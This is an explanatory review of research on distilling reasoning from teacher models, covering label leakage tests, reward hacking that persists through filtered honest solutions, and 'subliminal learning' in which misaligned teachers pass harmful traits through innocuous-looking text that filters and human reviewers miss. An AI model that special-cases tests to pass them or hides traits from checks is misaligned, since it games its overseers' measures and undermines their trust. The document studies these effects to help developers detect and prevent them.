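Developers can check a few hundred rationales for all three forms of leakage. They need a comparison group, because sound reasoning also points towards the answer and models invent facts even when they haven't seen the label. The best comparison is with rationales the same teacher wrote for the same problems without seeing the label.

1. **Guess the label.** Delete the final answer from each rationale, keep only the first fifth of the text and hide the problem. Ask another model to guess the label from what is left.
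2. **Look for outside facts.** List each statement about the particular case and mark those that are neither in the input nor follow from it.
3. **Swap the label.** Have the teacher write two rationales for the gold label and one for a wrong label, then compare the evidence they use.

Suppose developers run the guessing test on 200 messages, half of them complaints. The guesser finds the right label for 62% of the blind rationales and 81% of the answer-conditioned ones. The standard error of the difference is about 4 points, so a 19-point gap is far too large to be chance, and the teacher's answer-conditioned rationales are revealing the label early. The even split matters because if 90% of the messages had the same label, a guesser could score 90% by always choosing it. Cutting the rationales short matters too, because a complete rationale should reveal its conclusion.

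General knowledge doesn't count as an outside fact. A rationale for the 18-year-old patient may include the fact that nemaline myopathy produces rod-shaped bodies in muscle tissue. But if it includes a biopsy result showing them in this patient, and the history records no biopsy, the teacher model generated that finding to fit the diagnosis. A judge model can do most of the marking, but a person should check a sample of its decisions.

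Swapping the label is the only one of the three tests designed to detect steering. It needs two rationales for the gold label because a teacher's wording varies between attempts even when the label stays the same. If the rationale for the wrong label differs from both much more than they differ from each other, the label is probably affecting which evidence the teacher picks. Peng and colleagues tried this kind of swap and found that the wording changed only slightly less with a skeleton than with the plain request (0.799 against 0.812 on a scale from 0 to 1).

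These comparisons are hardest to make on problems the teacher never solves without seeing the label, which are the ones where developers most want to show it. The comparison group then has to come from easier problems. Rationales written for those without the label often reach the answer early, so a guesser will do well on them, and the test will understate the leakage.

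## What the teacher's instructions and traits pass on

Even when a teacher never sees the gold label, its instructions and traits can affect its rationales in ways that an answer filter won't remove. Its developers may have told it to pass a set of tests by any means, or it may have picked up a harmful trait in its own training, and neither has to change the final answer. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) recall a well-known case of right behaviour for the wrong reason. A program was rewarded for collecting a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level, so it learned to run right instead of looking for the coin.

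### How honest answers can teach a dishonest habit

The filter doesn't change the relative frequency of the rationales that pass, so an instruction that shaped them can still influence the student after developers delete it from the prompt.

Suppose developers tell a teacher model to pass a program's tests by any means. To use invented figures, 50% of its rationales discuss a shortcut, and 40% of those go on to take it. A filter that catches all cheating discards the 20% of rationales that take the shortcut. The 80% that remain include the 30% that discuss a shortcut but don't take it, so 37.5% of the accepted rationales (30/80) still discuss one.

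Suppose that before this training, a student considers shortcuts on 2% of problems and takes 40% of those shortcuts, so it cheats on 0.8% of problems. The accepted rationales teach it to consider shortcuts far more often, but also to reject them. If it ends up considering them on 37.5% of problems, it will cheat more than before unless it takes fewer than about 2% of them. A student that already considered shortcuts on 90% of problems and usually took them would probably learn to cheat less from the same data.

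### Honest solutions from a prompt that encouraged cheating

*Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025) tested this on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model that served as both teacher and student. Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting the scoring method instead of doing the task. The model received coding problems, each with a set of test cases that included a wrong one. In one problem, the program had to return the smallest of three numbers, but one test gave 20 as the correct answer for 10, 20 and 0. A program could pass every test only by special-casing, which means returning the expected output for that particular input.

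The researchers instructed the teacher to pass the tests even if that meant special-casing, and warned it that it wouldn't be rewarded otherwise. Under this prompt, it special-cased 28% of its solutions. The researchers collected ten attempts per problem, used a judge model to help select honest solutions, and filtered out any remaining hacks. They also read many of the solutions and removed two or three hacks that the judge had missed, which left 146 examples. An ordinary filter that ran the tests would have kept the special-cased programs and rejected the honest ones.

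The researchers trained one copy of the model with the hack-encouraging instruction still in the prompt and another with it removed, a step they call re-contextualisation. They tested both on new problems from the same dataset. The copy trained with the instruction special-cased less often than it had before training. The copy trained without it special-cased significantly more often, although every solution in its training data was honest.

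Some of the rationales help explain this. Half of the rationales mentioned a test case, 32% stated an intention to pass the tests, and 20% identified a test as wrong. In one, the model noticed that a test expected 10 as the largest of three numbers that included 30. It planned to return the first number in such cases, then wrote a program that correctly returned the largest. A filter that checks only the program would keep this rationale, including the plan. Most rationales were less suspicious, and the researchers judged seven out of ten randomly chosen ones to be innocent.

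They also trained other OpenAI models on GPT-4o-mini's honest solutions. When the training prompt left out the instruction, GPT-4o special-cased more than it had before training, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had started at high rates, special-cased less. As in the invented example, the same data raised a low cheating rate and lowered a high one. But every model special-cased more when trained without the instruction than with it.

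### Limits and objections

The experiment covers one coding dataset and a multiple-choice version of it. The researchers think this mechanism is almost certainly not why leading models hack rewards today. They published the work on the forum LessWrong, where readers raised further doubts.

One suspected a selection effect, in which the filter removes problems where hacking comes naturally and leaves those where the closest a model can come to hacking is talking about it. The researchers replied that with ten attempts they could often find an honest solution even to problems with high hacking rates. If the model hacks a problem 80% of the time, there is an 89% chance that at least one of ten attempts will be honest, so few problems should have dropped out.

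Another reader asked whether the training set was free of hacks. The manual checks help address this concern, as does the multiple-choice version, in which the model chose between an honest program and a special-cased one. That version showed the same effect without needing a judge.

A third objection is stronger, though it doesn't affect the main result. The researchers reported that training on honest solutions without the instruction produced nearly as much hacking as training on special-cased solutions with it. But a model trained with the instruction in its prompt can simply learn to obey it, so this comparison makes the honest data look worse than it should.

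Several readers asked the researchers to train a student on the programs without the reasoning, and guessed that most of the extra hacking would disappear. The researchers agreed that this experiment would be valuable. They also considered choosing honest solutions whose reasoning doesn't mention tests. The researcher who ran the experiments predicted that if this halved the mentions of tests, the effect would shrink by 40% for GPT-4o-mini and by 70% for the other models.

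Alex Turner, who supervised the work, saw the result as support for his view that training strengthens whatever computations led to a rewarded output. A commenter answered that the experiment supports a narrower claim, that a model trained on a line of reasoning will use it more. Training favours the easiest way to produce the same words, which need not be the computation that originally produced them. Even the narrower claim is a problem for developers who filter rationales.

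### Traits in text that looks harmless

A reader could find the talk of tests in those rationales, but Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) reported in *Subliminal Learning* that models can also pass on traits through text with no visible sign of them. In their main experiment, they told a teacher model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A student model trained on the numbers became much more likely to name the owl as its favourite animal.

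The researchers ran a similar experiment with chains of thought. Fine-tuning on insecure code had made the teacher misaligned, meaning that it gave harmful or malicious answers to ordinary questions. It wrote reasoning for mathematics problems, and the researchers kept only rationales that reached the correct answer and showed no sign of misalignment. The student, which started from the same model as the teacher, still began to give misaligned answers to open-ended questions, while control students trained on aligned teachers' rationales did not.

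The peer-reviewed version, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (2026), appeared in *Nature*. Its abstract describes mathematical reasoning and code as more realistic cases than number sequences. Filtering reasoning traces for correct answers and harmful content had not stopped student models from picking up the teacher's traits. Cloud and colleagues also used language models to look for the hidden traits and read many examples themselves, but neither method reliably found them.

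The transfer depended on which model the student was based on. Numbers from a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano affected a student based on GPT-4.1 nano, but not one based on Qwen2.5. Transfer also occurred in both directions between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, probably because OpenAI had trained both from the same earlier checkpoint.

A theorem in the paper helps to explain why a shared origin matters. In a simplified version, let θ₀ be the parameters from which both models start, and θ₀ + δ the teacher's parameters after a small amount of training. On any input, the teacher's output differs from the student's by about Jδ, where the matrix J describes how outputs respond to small parameter changes. One training step that reduces the squared difference moves the student's parameters in the direction JᵀJδ. The overlap between this direction and the teacher's own change is

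δ · JᵀJδ = |Jδ|² ≥ 0.

A small enough step on any input therefore can't move the student away from the teacher. If the two models start from different parameters, the student has a different J, and the overlap can be negative. The argument applies only to one small step and doesn't predict which of the teacher's traits the student will acquire first. Experiments are needed to determine whether ordinary fine-tuning, with thousands of steps on sampled text, behaves the same way.

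### A direction inside the model

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, looked for the trait in the models' activations, the internal numbers that a model computes as it reads text. They compared a teacher's activations h on each prompt x with and without an instruction such as "You love cats":

v = average over x of [h(x with the trait instruction) − h(x with a neutral instruction)].

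Here, v is a steering vector, a direction that researchers can add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Adding v to an ordinary model largely reproduced the effect of the instruction. Fine-tuning a student on the teacher's numbers shifted the student's activations in nearly the same direction.

The researchers then removed v from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, and students trained on those numbers acquired almost none of the trait. When they reset a trained student's activations along its own learned direction, more than half of the trait disappeared. The account also predicts which traits will transfer. Across 16 animals, preferences for those whose vectors worked best on the teacher's model tended to transfer best. The vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs had no effect, and preferences for those animals didn't transfer.

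This also suggests why a shared base model matters. A steering vector changes the meaning of a model's text, but it also has side effects specific to that model, such as making certain numbers slightly more likely. Filtering removes the change in meaning but leaves the side effects. A student with the same internal layout can reproduce them by learning the vector, which also gives it the trait, while a student with a different layout would have to fit them some other way.

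Blank and colleagues report that the student's vector didn't account for all of its behaviour, and that one of their two main models showed much weaker transfer than the other. Most of their evidence comes from teachers given a simple preference in their prompt, while the misaligned teacher in Cloud and colleagues' reasoning experiment had acquired its trait through fine-tuning.

### Is it an artefact of low-rank fine-tuning?

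Many researchers fine-tune models with low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. LoRA freezes a model's weight matrices and trains a small correction to each, which is the product of two thin matrices. The width of these matrices is the rank, and a lower rank gives the model fewer ways to change.

In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that transfer was strongest at intermediate LoRA ranks and disappeared when they trained all of a model's weights. Blank and colleagues had also found no transfer under full fine-tuning. If both findings held in general, developers could avoid the problem by not using LoRA.

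Nief and colleagues also found that transfer depended heavily on the system prompt, the instructions at the start of a model's input. They trained a Qwen student on numbers from a teacher that favored wolves, using a system prompt that identified the student as ChatGPT. The student named the wolf in 98% of its answers under that prompt, but in fewer than 1% under Qwen's usual prompt. A developer who tests a student under a different prompt from the one used in training could therefore miss an acquired trait.

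The claim about LoRA has not held up. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) pointed out that Nief and colleagues had used the same learning rate for all ranks, although low ranks need a higher one. When Feng and colleagues tuned the learning rate for each rank, the lowest ranks transferred the trait most strongly. After training on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher model that favored cats, a rank-1 student named the cat 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student. Full fine-tuning also passed on the preference strongly with 500,000 different sequences, but not when a small dataset was repeated many times.

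In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) likewise found transfer under full fine-tuning, in a much smaller model. Because they used plain gradient descent, their result also counts against Blank and colleagues' conclusion that transfer needs an optimiser that adjusts the step size for each parameter. So LoRA makes subliminal learning easier but isn't necessary for it. The experiments on what causes subliminal learning mostly used number sequences and simple preferences, so they don't show how much data it would take to pass on a harmful trait through long rationales.

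### How much depends on the data and the training method

In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) measured how much misalignment transfers through mathematics. Their teachers were copies of Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned to give bad advice or criticism on medicine or sport. The students started from the original model, and one group learned from the teachers' answers to harmless general prompts, while another learned from the teachers' work on MATH competition problems.

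The table gives average rates of misaligned answers under three training methods. The teachers' average rate was 83.3%, and the original model's was 6.7%.

| How the student learned | General prompts | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the teacher's text | 57.6% | 25.6% |
| Writing its own text, which the teacher scored | 67.2% | 24.5% |
| Matching the teacher's full probabilities on the teacher's text | 71.5% | 31.8% |

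Mathematics prompts transferred much less misalignment than general prompts, even with six times as many examples. But the resulting misalignment rate of 25.6% is still nearly four times the original, and developers use the same method on filtered rationales. Training on mathematics probably isn't harmful in itself, since an aligned teacher reduced misalignment on every kind of data the researchers tried.

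Askin and colleagues then tested the teacher's influence separately from that of the text. In one test, students learned to match a misaligned teacher's probabilities on the correct solutions that came with MATH, none of which the teacher had written. The students still gave misaligned answers 21.8% of the time. In another, a teacher misaligned on medical tutoring scored text from a model misaligned on sports summaries. The student's misalignment followed the teacher's pattern and averaged 51.7%, compared with 52.8% when the medical teacher wrote the text itself. They conclude that the teacher determines where misalignment appears, while the data control how much of it is passed on.

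A teacher can pass on a trait without writing any text or giving token probabilities. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the student wrote its own answers and a judge model only scored them, but the student still picked up the judge's preference. The researchers detected no transfer when they built the judge on a different model.

### When teacher and student come from different families

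Readable habits and hidden statistical traces call for different precautions. Any capable student can learn a readable habit, such as discussing tests, from the meaning of the text, while the transfer of a hidden trace depends on details that the teacher and student share. Alex Cloud said in IBM's *AI models are picking up hidden habits from each other* that subliminal learning required a common base model, so developers needed to worry about it only in a limited number of settings.

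Tang and colleagues have since shown that this requirement has exceptions. They trained many small students on numbers generated by teachers that preferred certain animals, and counted a transfer as clear when the student's preference was stronger than that of every control student.

| Teacher and student | Runs with clear transfer | Median gain in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
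| Pythia models with different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Pythia and OLMo, two separate families | 14% | 2.5 points |

Traits do transfer between model families, but only weakly, at least through sampled text. Feng and colleagues also found only weak transfer between different base models. Using a teacher from a different family is a less dependable protection when the student learns from the teacher's token probabilities. With that method, Tang and colleagues passed on a preference for bears in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, and teachers with different origins from the student sometimes transferred more than a teacher made from the student's own base model.

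Ordinary prose can carry more of a teacher's traits across model families than numbers do. In Feng and colleagues' phantom transfer experiment, a teacher with a preference, for example for the United Kingdom, answered everyday questions. The researchers removed every answer that a judge model flagged as hinting at the preference, but the remaining answers still influenced students from other families. Later investigators found that the filter had missed faint cues in the text's meaning, which people and language models could often identify, so this transfer doesn't need a hidden code.

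When a student learns from rationales written by a model of another family, as the Qwen and Llama students of DeepSeek's R1 did, habits visible in the text are therefore the greater concern. The hacking experiment supports this, because GPT-4o-mini's reasoning increased special-casing in other models compared with training that kept the instruction. However, all of those models came from OpenAI and may have more in common than outsiders know. When a model trains on its own rationales, or on those of a teacher descended from the same base, traits can pass by both routes. Rastogi and colleagues' exam model and Tencent's robot model are examples.

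Developers can search rationales for habits that a reader can spot and discard the worst rationales, or write the teacher's instructions so that it has no reason to discuss shortcuts. To find traits that aren't visible in the text, they have to examine the teacher, including its behaviour on questions unrelated to the training problems. Keeping a risky instruction in the student's training prompt reduced special-casing in the 2025 experiment, but developers need to test a student trained that way with and without the instruction.

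## Does filtering by the answer make a better student?

The simplest alternative to filtering is to train the student on everything the teacher wrote, including the wrong answers. Filtering takes compute and discards data, so it is worth doing only if it produces a better student. The evidence that it does is mixed, partly because most experiments changed several things at once.

### What a fair comparison holds fixed

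Suppose a teacher makes 500 attempts at easy problems and gets 90% of them right, and 500 at hard problems and gets 30% right. The filter keeps 450 easy rationales and 150 hard ones. Researchers could compare these 600 rationales with any of three unfiltered datasets.

| Unfiltered dataset | Easy | Hard | Wrong answers | Differs from the filtered set in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 500 | 500 | 400 | Size, mix of problems, correctness |
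| 600 at random | 300 | 300 | 240 | Mix of problems, correctness |
| 600 with the same problem mix | 450 | 150 | 150 | Correctness |

Only the last comparison isolates correctness. It still has to use the same teacher throughout, and researchers should match the lengths of the rationales because failed attempts are often longer.

A developer who has already paid for all 1,000 rationales may care more about the first comparison. Let v be the average benefit of adding a correct rationale to the training set, and w the average benefit of adding a wrong one. Discarding the wrong rationales helps only if w is negative, while replacing them with correct ones helps whenever w is less than v. If w is positive but less than v, discarding the wrong rationales makes the student worse, even though replacing them would make it better.

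### OpenThoughts with and without a check

The OpenThoughts project ran the most extensive tests. For each of three subjects, Guha and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 write 63,200 answers, 16 per question. They applied various filters and trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 31,600 of the answers that passed. The table shows average scores on eight benchmarks by the subject of the training data.

| Training answers | Code | Mathematics | Science |
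|---|---|---|---|
| All 63,200 | 42.2 | 41.9 | 38.3 |
| 31,600 at random | 39.8 | 41.6 | 36.5 |
| 31,600 that agree with the majority | 41.3 | 41.0 | 35.7 |
| 31,600 that GPT-4o-mini judged correct | 40.7 | 40.0 | 35.6 |

With equally sized datasets, both filters did slightly better than random selection on code and slightly worse on mathematics and science. Neither beat training on all the data. The gaps between filtered and random data were at most 1.6 points, with a standard error of about 0.6.

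These filters relied on GPT-4o-mini instead of gold labels. It judged the answers without a reference, although it is much weaker at mathematics than DeepSeek-R1, and it also picked out the majority answers. Filtering against reliable recorded answers might work better.

The project's earlier dataset, OpenThoughts-114K, did use such a comparison for mathematics, and test cases for code. DeepSeek-R1 attempted 173,000 questions, and about 114,000 of its rationales passed. Guha and colleagues later trained students on both the filtered and unfiltered versions.

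| Student | Verified | Unverified |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 41.9 | 45.0 |
| 32 billion parameters | 64.5 | 62.1 |

The large student did better with verified data even though the unverified dataset was about 50% larger, so verification may help large students. The small student did better with unverified data. Verification may hurt small students, but the extra examples could also explain this result, so it is weaker evidence.

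Science scores changed the most for both students, by 5.0 and 3.2 points. The project had not verified any science rationales, so removing wrong science answers can't explain this. The changed mix of subjects might, or chance might, since the table compares only one student of each kind. Bespoke Labs' *Scaling up Open Reasoning with OpenThinker-32B* presents the 32-billion-parameter result as a reason to verify, but notes that unverified data are easier to collect in bulk.

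The strictness of the check also mattered. The developers had used a language model to compare mathematics answers. When they instead used Math-Verify, a program that parses and compares expressions, only 83,000 examples passed and the student's MATH500 score fell from 89.0% to 82.2%. The program probably rejected many correct answers that it couldn't parse.

Some problems, such as proofs, have no short answer to compare. Removing proof questions from the dataset lowered the small student's average from 41.9 to 39.4. For code, the researchers also tried filtering with unit tests written by GPT-4o-mini. A student trained on 16,000 examples filtered this way scored 36.0% on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench, compared with 38.5% for one trained on 16,000 random examples.

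Guha and colleagues dropped answer filtering for their third dataset. The model they trained on it, OpenThinker3-7B, averaged 55.3% on 12 benchmarks, compared with 42.9% for DeepSeek's distilled model of the same size. They had also changed the teacher and the questions, so this doesn't show that dropping the filter helped. The choice of questions made a much bigger difference than any answer filter. Models trained on the best and worst sources of programming questions scored 17.2 points apart.

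### Failed attempts at hard problems

Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hint Tuning*, report that filtering did much more harm. They wanted a reasoning model to write less on easy problems. The model wrote a rationale for each of 1,000 problems. A companion model that doesn't reason at length then tried to solve each problem with progressively more of that rationale as a hint. They kept only as much of the rationale as the companion needed, or all of it if the companion kept failing, and trained the reasoning model on the result.

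They compared training on all 1,000 rationales with training on the 421 that had correct answers. HMMT, like AIME, is a mathematics competition.

| Training rationales | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 73.3% | 40.0% |
| All 1,000 | 50.0% | 53.3% |
| 421 correct | 43.3% | 33.3% |

The filter mostly removed long, exploratory rationales on difficult problems. The standard deviation of rationale length was about 36,300 tokens in the full set and 8,300 in the filtered one. Fan and colleagues concluded that a student model can still learn useful habits from failed attempts, such as breaking a problem into parts and checking intermediate results.

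The experiment doesn't fully support this conclusion. The full set was more than twice as large and contained harder problems, and the researchers didn't train a student on 421 rationales chosen at random. The paper is also unclear about how the failed examples ended. Its formula places the recorded answer after every rationale, but its discussion describes incorrect final answers.

The scores are also noisy. Each competition has 30 problems, so the gaps equal two problems on AIME and six on HMMT. In the paper's main results, which average 16 attempts per problem, the full method scored 59.4% on AIME and 32.7% on HMMT, apparently with the same model. That HMMT score is slightly lower than the table's score for correct rationales.

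Losing hard problems may hurt the student more than losing long rationales. Guha and colleagues kept only the eight longest or the eight shortest of the 16 answers to each question, and the average scores were within 1.3 points of each other. When they instead removed every rationale over 8,192 tokens from a set of 12,000 examples, the student's average fell from 51.4% to 42.3%. The length limit made the dataset smaller and presumably removed many hard problems entirely, as an answer filter can.

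### Training only on wrong answers

In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) trained some students only on rationales that ended in wrong answers. For most tasks, the teacher was Gemma 2 27B, which made 64 attempts at each problem. When a problem had both correct and wrong rationales, they randomly picked one of each. They then compared students trained on the correct rationales, the wrong rationales, or human-written solutions. The tasks included MBPP, a set of short Python problems, and Countdown, which asks for a sequence of arithmetic operations that turns given numbers into a target.

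| Task | Student | Human solutions | Wrong rationales | Correct rationales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | Gemma 2 2B | 17% | 19% | 23% |
| MATH500 | Gemma 2 9B | 30% | 32% | 34% |
| GSM8K | Gemma 2 2B | 29% | 40% | 38% |
| GSM8K | Llama 3.1 8B | 39% | 59% | 58% |
| MBPP | Llama 3.1 8B | 40% | 43% | 49% |
| Countdown | Llama 3.1 8B | – | 21% | 38% |

Wrong rationales from a model beat correct solutions from people in every row that has both. Correct rationales from the same model did even better, except on GSM8K, where the wrong ones led by one or two points. The teacher made 64 attempts at each of about 7,500 GSM8K problems and gave a wrong answer to only 594 of them. The researchers matched these with 594 correct rationales drawn at random from a pool of 6,913. The wrong rationales therefore came from harder problems, which may explain their lead. The results are better evidence against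 training on human solutions than against filtering a model's output.

Chandra and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that a student learns more easily from text that resembles its own. Before training, the smaller Gemma model's loss per token was 0.86 on human solutions, 0.57 on correct rationales and 0.58 on wrong ones. To test this explanation, they had the teacher paraphrase the human solutions without changing the reasoning. Training on the paraphrases raised MATH500 accuracy from 17% to 20% for the smaller Gemma student and from 30% to 37% for the larger one.

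Their other explanation is that a rationale with a wrong answer often contains many correct steps. They read ten rationales with correct answers and ten with wrong answers from each of two teachers. Among those with wrong answers, six from the first teacher and seven from the second had only minor problems. Among those with correct answers, four from the first teacher and two from the second were fundamentally flawed.

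In another control, the researchers had the teacher write completely flawed rationales, with invented formulas and false lemmas. They mixed these with correct rationales and trained the smaller Gemma model on each mixture.

| Share of flawed rationales | MATH500 accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0% | 23% |
| 25% | 18% |
| 50% | 14% |
| 75% | 12% |
| 100% | 8% |

The initial loss was nearly the same for every mixture, so resemblance to the student's own text can't explain the decline. Correctness matters when style is held constant. Training on ordinary wrong rationales gave 19%, about the same as training on a mixture in which a quarter of the examples were completely flawed.

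These scores are each student's highest during training, so they are somewhat optimistic. Most of the students also started out weak. Qwen2.5-1.5B, which already solved 53% of MATH500 problems, gained little from any of the mathematics data.

### Learning from correct and wrong rationales together

Developers can also keep the wrong rationales and label them as wrong for the student. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations Between Question and Answer via Chain-of-Thought Correctness Perception Distillation* (Xie, Yao and colleagues, 2025) uses two training tasks. In one, the student sees a question and writes a correct rationale, the words "the rationale is right" and the answer. In the other, it sees the question, a wrong rationale and the words "the rationale is wrong", and writes the correct rationale.

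Because a correct answer can follow bad reasoning, the method also gives each example in the first task a weight. If L_r is the student's loss on the rationale and L_a its loss on the answer, the weight is proportional to

exp(−(L_r + L_a + |L_r − L_a|)/τ),

where τ controls how unequal the weights are. The sum in the brackets equals twice the larger of the two losses, so an example counts for little if the student finds either its rationale or its answer improbable. This may suppress poor rationales, but it may also suppress hard problems.

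With Llama 2 7B as the student, ordinary training on the teacher's rationales gave an average accuracy of 44.3% on five test sets. The correction task alone raised this to 51.8%, the weights alone to 49.4%, and the two together to 52.9%. Xie and colleagues didn't test whether simply imitating the wrong rationales would also help.

Another method trains on pairs, making a corrected solution more likely relative to the wrong one it came from. In *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B reached 22.2% accuracy with this method, compared with 11.0% after fine-tuning on the corrected solutions alone. Pairing each corrected solution with a random wrong one gave 19.8%. Removing the quality filter lowered accuracy by only 1.2 points, so contrasting corrected solutions with wrong ones helped far more than filtering did. Mahan and colleagues' judge model had likewise improved much more when its training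 included failures.

Corrected versions of the student's mistakes may also be better training examples than fresh solutions from a teacher. *Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) compared the two using the same problems, teacher, number of examples and answer checker. Training on the corrected mistakes led to scores 3.1 points higher for a Llama student and 1.9 points higher for a DeepSeek student. Every rationale in both sets had a correct answer, so the difference came from something the answer check doesn't measure.

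Repairing faulty rationales can also recover problems that a filter would lose. *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* (2026) inserted hints where a model's reasoning had gone wrong. Training on the 768 rationales that the model had got right unaided produced part of the average improvement seen with the repaired set, but none of the improvement on AIME. The repaired rationales also needed cleaning, and removing 121 with generation failures, such as leaked blocks of reasoning, raised the gain on AIME from 1.0 to 3.9 points.

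### When filtered rationales do worse than bare answers

On some tasks, a student trained on filtered rationales does worse than one trained on answers alone. *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared the two ways of training Llama 2 7B across 18 datasets. GPT-3.5 attempted each question up to ten times, and the researchers kept only the rationales that led to correct answers.

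Rationales raised accuracy by more than 40 points on all four mathematics datasets and helped on two sets of school science questions. But they lowered accuracy on 11 of the 18 datasets, including many on language tasks such as classifying topics. The student and teacher date from 2023, but accuracy on some tasks also fell with newer teachers, Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o-mini.

Zhu and colleagues also measured reliability by how well the student's confidence matched its accuracy. They sampled ten answers to each question and took the share that agreed with the most common answer as the confidence. They then sorted the predictions into ten bins by confidence and calculated the expected calibration error:

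Σ (share of predictions in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|.

Training on rationales gave better calibration than training on bare answers on 12 of the 18 datasets. A student that is always 90% confident but right 60% of the time has a calibration error of 0.3. On the five datasets where rationales helped calibration most, the average error was 0.506 after training on bare answers and 0.059 after training on rationales. Changes in accuracy and calibration had a correlation of 0.97.

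The content of the rationales caused the harm. When the researchers replaced the rationales with meaningless filler of the same length, accuracy returned to about the level of training on answers alone. They also read 100 cases that the student trained on answers alone got right and the student trained on rationales got wrong. In 75 of these, the reasoning was illogical or off topic, and in 23 it mostly repeated the question.

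Every rationale in the study had passed the filter, so the results don't show whether unfiltered ones would have been worse. Several datasets have only a few possible labels, so rationales that reached the correct label by luck may have caused some of the harm.

### Conditions that favour filtering

Filtering matters most when the teacher often fails and its failures contain serious errors. If 95% of attempts are correct, removing the rest can't change the dataset much. Earlier work that Chandra and colleagues cite found that models tolerate many isolated mistakes but few errors that corrupt every later step. This may be why all three students scored 16 to 20 points higher with correct rationales than with wrong ones on Countdown, where one wrong operation ruins the result.

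The case for filtering is also strong when the student will copy facts. A student can memorise a false statement about a drug and repeat it to a patient, whereas an arithmetic slip in one rationale teaches it no general rule. Direct tests of filtering on fact-heavy tasks are hard to find. The closest evidence comes from Jiang and colleagues, who trained a student model on medical questions. On questions the model got wrong both before and after training, 74.8% of its reasoning steps contained factual errors, about twice the rate on questions it got right both times. An answer filter would therefore at least remove that model's worst rationales.

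Filtering also needs a reliable check and answers that are hard to guess. The teacher should write its rationales without seeing the answer, because Lee and colleagues found that a correctness check can't detect the damage from rationales written with the answer in view. Developers should also be able to replace discarded rationales with correct ones for the same problems, or they will lose hard problems along with the errors. When the teacher is strong, the labels are doubtful, or the discarded rationales can't be replaced, training on all the rationales is often better.

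Developers can test this on their own data by training three small student models. The first is trained on filtered rationales, the second on an equal number of unfiltered rationales for the same problems, and the third on the whole unfiltered set. Comparing the first two shows whether correct answers help, and comparing the first with the third shows whether they help enough to make up for the smaller dataset.
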